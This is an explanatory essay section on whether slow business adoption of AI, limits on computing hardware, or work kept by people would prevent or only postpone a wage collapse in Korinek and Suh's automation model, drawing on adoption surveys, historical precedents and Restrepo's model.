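The 27 percent figure is the product of the share of tasks AI affects (0.5), the adoption share (0.6), and the share of AI use that replaces the worker (0.9). The 54 percent figure is where wages finish collapsing if nobody adds capital.

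These percentages are only roughly comparable. Acemoglu weights tasks by wages and includes those where AI only helps a worker. The 27 percent figure is also weighted by wages, but it excludes work where AI only helps and counts individual pieces of work, so it can include the contracts AI reviews even if people review others. Korinek and Suh weight all tasks equally and count what machines can do, which in their model is the same as what machines actually do while labour is scarce.

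Even with identical measures, wages would depend on the capital stock as well as the share of work automated. In Korinek and Suh's equations, automating 27 percent of the initial human tasks with no new capital lowers the wage by about 21 percent. If the capital stock also grows by 56 percent, the wage rises by about 25 percent. Slower adoption would allow more time for that investment.

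## Would slow adoption prevent the collapse or only postpone it?

In Korinek and Suh's model, slow adoption postpones the wage collapse but does not prevent it if machines eventually take over every task. It prevents a permanent collapse if people keep some share of the work indefinitely, or if their share shrinks slowly enough for investment to keep up. Either way, wages would not collapse after three years as they do in the scenario, because that timing requires firms to quickly adopt machines that still fall short of AGI.

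### Why earlier technologies took decades

Electric power is the usual precedent for slow adoption. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how factories began to install electric motors in the late nineteenth century but saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, though newer technologies spread faster.

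In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the example of electrification to AI. They separate four steps: developing a capability, building products with it, people learning to use them, and organisations and laws adapting. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that better AI does not remove the obstacles in the later steps, so their forecast of slow change doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

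### How much businesses use AI now

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used it in at least one business function, according to the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because large firms are more likely to use AI.

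Use has grown since then. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which tabulates the Bureau's data, shows 24.6 percent of firms using AI in early October 2026 and 25.0 percent at the start of November. These figures are not strictly comparable because the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question between the two surveys. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that an executive order prompted the change. He also calculates that use among firms with at least 250 employees has recently averaged about 41 percent.

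If AI use keeps growing by about 8 percentage points a year, half of US firms will use it by late 2029. Some reports suggest that more than half already do. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. That figure comes from the payments company Ramp, and Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026* that it covers only businesses in Ramp's own transaction sample.

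A firm that uses AI may use it for very little of its work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 percent of adopters in the winter survey used it in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, about as long as wages take to collapse in the aggressive scenario, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent.

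Even heavy use of AI doesn't always produce much more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. One likely reason is that people still have to decide what to build, review the code and get it released. Korinek and Suh's assumption that tasks are gross complements predicts this result. The finding is evidence for slow growth while people still do those other tasks, but it is weak evidence about what happens once machines can do them too.

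### Would AGI spread faster?

One reply is that generative AI is already spreading unusually fast. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that people in the US adopted it faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of people in a national survey used it for work by November 2025. But many use it only occasionally. In his conference slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan compares an earlier figure of 40 percent of US adults with an estimate that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish between deployment and diffusion. A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new capability overnight, yet almost a year after ChatGPT gained its "thinking" models, less than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day.

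The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, rejects the historical comparison. He argues that people use diffusion lag to excuse missing capabilities, and that firms make limited use of current AI because it can't learn on the job as a person does. He quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled and entrepreneurial immigrants join the economy without decades of reorganisation, and argues that AGI could do whatever they do. Patel adds that AGI would be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it could read the company's files in minutes and the employer could copy a system that had already proved itself instead of risking a bad hire.

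This is a good argument against treating AGI like electricity. Unlike an electric motor, AGI could by definition plan a factory's reorganisation, write the software and train the staff. It could also run new firms with no old processes to replace, and their competition would put pressure on slower rivals. Yotzov and colleagues already find higher AI use among younger firms.

But the comparison with immigrants has limits. Immigrants need visas and sometimes professional licences, and few arrive relative to the size of the workforce. The aggressive scenario requires machines to take over about half of all human work in under three years. AGI would not automatically have the legal right to practise medicine, customers' trust, or enough robots and chips. Low adoption today is therefore weak evidence about delays caused by AI's own shortcomings, but better evidence about delays caused by law,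 liability and physical equipment.

Patel's argument also gives little support to the three-year date. For wages to collapse by then, firms would have to move at full speed to adopt systems less capable than AGI, and Patel says they have good reason not to adopt such systems widely. He expects AGI in the next decade or two, so he rejects both the slow-adoption objection and the five-year forecast.

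Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and consider this more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that even if the effects of AI are gradual at first, that doesn't show the technology will continue to behave like earlier ones. Korinek and colleagues write that the muted effects on the labour market so far are consistent with both a modest path and the very beginning of an extreme one.

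### Delays that end

If firms adopted every new capability ten years late, the wage in Korinek and Suh's model would collapse after about 13 years instead of three.

Spreading automation over 20 years instead of five delays the collapse more, because it gives people time to invest. With no new capital, the wage would collapse after about 11 years, by the same hand calculation as before. Investment can delay the collapse further, but not beyond year 20, when automation is complete.

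Slower adoption can also make the eventual fall larger. If automation were slow enough for capital to keep up fully, the wage would be about 14, ten times its starting level, when machines did 90 percent of tasks. It would still drop to 0.5 once machines did all of them.

Postponement would still be valuable, because workers would earn more in the meantime and could buy capital, and many would retire before the collapse. General technological progress would also raise the level to which wages fall, although progress of 1 percent a year would take about a century to lift that level to the initial wage.

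Wages depend on how quickly firms hand over tasks once they begin, as well as on when they begin. If firms automated nothing more until AGI arrived in year five and then handed over all remaining tasks within two years, the wage would collapse about a year after AGI arrived, again assuming no new capital.

The slow-adoption view may itself imply that the collapse would only be postponed. In his slides, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes him to expect a gradual path to AGI or something very like it, with systems that can substitute for people in much of their work. If that reading is right, his view resembles a slower version of the baseline AGI scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to predict what follows the period they describe.

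### The limit set by computing hardware

A shortage of computer chips can delay automation even when firms are eager to adopt it. Korinek and Suh study this delay in the extension of their model that ties each unit of capital to one task. When a large block of tasks suddenly becomes automatable, the computing equipment to perform them doesn't exist yet, so people continue to do all of them.

As firms install computing equipment, it replaces workers and pushes wages down, while the return on older capital rises. Once all workers are in tasks that machines can't do, further investment raises wages again. The very high return on computing equipment then falls until it matches the return on other capital. Korinek and Suh accept that this adjustment may take a long time. Wages would not recover after full automation, because no human tasks would remain.

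Restrepo distinguishes two routes to AGI. In the first, algorithms are the limit, so firms automate each kind of work as soon as it becomes possible, and wages can drop suddenly. The aggressive scenario resembles this case. In the second, computing power is the limit, so firms automate work only when they have enough hardware to make it worthwhile. Pay for particular skills can fall for a time, but total wages rise throughout the transition.

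Restrepo's result is more favourable to workers partly because his economy contains only labour and computing power, so cheaper computing benefits labour as a whole. In Korinek and Suh's extension, the owners of older capital can take the gain while wages fall. A hardware shortage would slow the transition in both models, but whether total wages rise in the meantime depends on who owns the other inputs to production.

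The shortage of computing power could be severe. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain 10^16 to 10^18, so all computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching 100 million workers would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much capacity, or 10 to 17 years if capacity doubled every year. These figures are rough, since the estimate of capacity dates from 2023 and AI may need much less computation than a brain for the same work. People can keep building hardware, so the limit would protect wages only temporarily.

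### Work that people keep

Korinek and Suh's second curve, Ψ, is the share of tasks that society hands over to machines. If Ψ eventually reaches 1, the gap between Ψ and Φ is only a delay. If it always stays below 1, people keep some work, for example as priests, judges or lawmakers.

If a share of work permanently stays with humans, wages can recover because capital keeps growing while the number of workers does not. This is why wages in the bout-of-automation scenario begin to recover around year nine, after a collapse much like the one in the aggressive scenario. So slow adoption in one part of the economy doesn't prevent several years of very low wages if adoption is fast elsewhere.

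The size of the protected share determines how long the recovery takes. If people kept 5 percent of all tasks, labour would become scarce again once there were 19 units of capital per worker, about six years after the collapse at the model's long-run saving rate. If they kept 1 percent, it would take about 15 years. If they kept 20 percent, labour would stay scarce throughout, though the wage would still fall by about 55 percent with no new capital.

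In the long run, wages in the model rise very high even if people keep only a small share of tasks. If they keep 5 percent and investment grows enough to bring the return on capital back to 14 percent, the wage would reach about 50, or 35 times its starting level. Every task is essential in the model, so the few that only people do become extremely valuable when machines are abundant.

Restrepo's model casts doubt on whether the jobs people keep would have this power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy must expand to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can leave at a fixed level without the price rising excessively. In his model, AI eventually takes over all bottleneck work, and people may keep some of the supplementary work. But their wages can't rise above the cost of the computing power that would replace them, because firms would then automate the work. His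 examples of supplementary work include hospitality, the arts and judicial work, so judges could keep their jobs without their pay growing along with the economy.

A legal ban on automation would remove that ceiling, since firms could no longer respond to high wages by using machines. But the ban would not make the work essential, and people might buy less of an expensive human service or choose something else. Protected jobs can sustain wages across the economy only if machines are kept out of them and people can't easily do without the work.

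The protection may also weaken over time. Korinek and Suh give two reasons, drawing on work by Korinek and Juelfs. If AI judges became demonstrably fairer than human ones, leaving cases to error-prone people might become hard to defend. And if robots became difficult to tell from people, customers might not know whether they were getting the human service they wanted. Restrepo similarly suggests that an AI therapist with enough computing power might be so good that few patients would insist on a human.

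### How slowly automation would have to proceed

People don't need to keep a fixed share of tasks forever. Korinek and Suh's Proposition 7 shows that wages can grow indefinitely even if the human share shrinks towards zero, provided that it shrinks slowly enough. The proposition assumes a constant saving rate and a human share that falls by a constant percentage each year, λg. With the paper's parameters, its formulas give these long-run results:

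| Yearly fall in the human share of tasks | Wage growth a year | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (business as usual) | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | Approaches 0 |
| 15% | 6% | Approaches 0 |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse to A | Approaches 0 |

Below 9 percent, faster automation raises wage growth, because it lets firms use plentiful capital in more tasks. Between 9 and 18 percent, capital can't keep up fully and wage growth slows. Above 18 percent, automation outruns investment and wages collapse. (For the middle range, the paper gives a labour share that approaches one. This appears to be a slip, since wages there grow more slowly than output, so their share must shrink.)

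These thresholds are only as certain as the parameters behind them. The upper one equals the economy's long-run growth rate, so it too depends heavily on A. With A = 0.2 instead of 0.5, wages would collapse if the human share fell by more than 3 percent a year, and would grow fastest if it fell by 1.5 percent a year. Wages would still avoid collapse under business as usual, but by a much smaller margin.

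In the AGI scenarios, the rate at which the human share of tasks falls eventually exceeds any such limit, because machines take over the same number of tasks each year from a shrinking remainder. In the 20-year scenario, the rate starts at 5 percent a year and is more than 18 percent from the fifteenth year. In the five-year scenario, it starts at 20 percent.

Korinek and Suh's Proposition 12 considers a government that limits automation to the pace at which wages grow fastest. In the 20-year scenario, this limit has no effect until about year 14, when machines can do 88 percent of tasks. In the five-year scenario, it applies from the first day, and by year five machines can do every task but do only about 75 percent of them. Korinek and Suh find that wages grow under this policy in both scenarios instead of collapsing.

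The policy reduces output only slightly at first. Output keeps growing, but the loss eventually reaches almost 100 percent of what the economy could have produced under full automation. The policy therefore makes the model's single household poorer overall, and the case for it depends on the benefit to people who have little capital and would otherwise receive little of the extra output.
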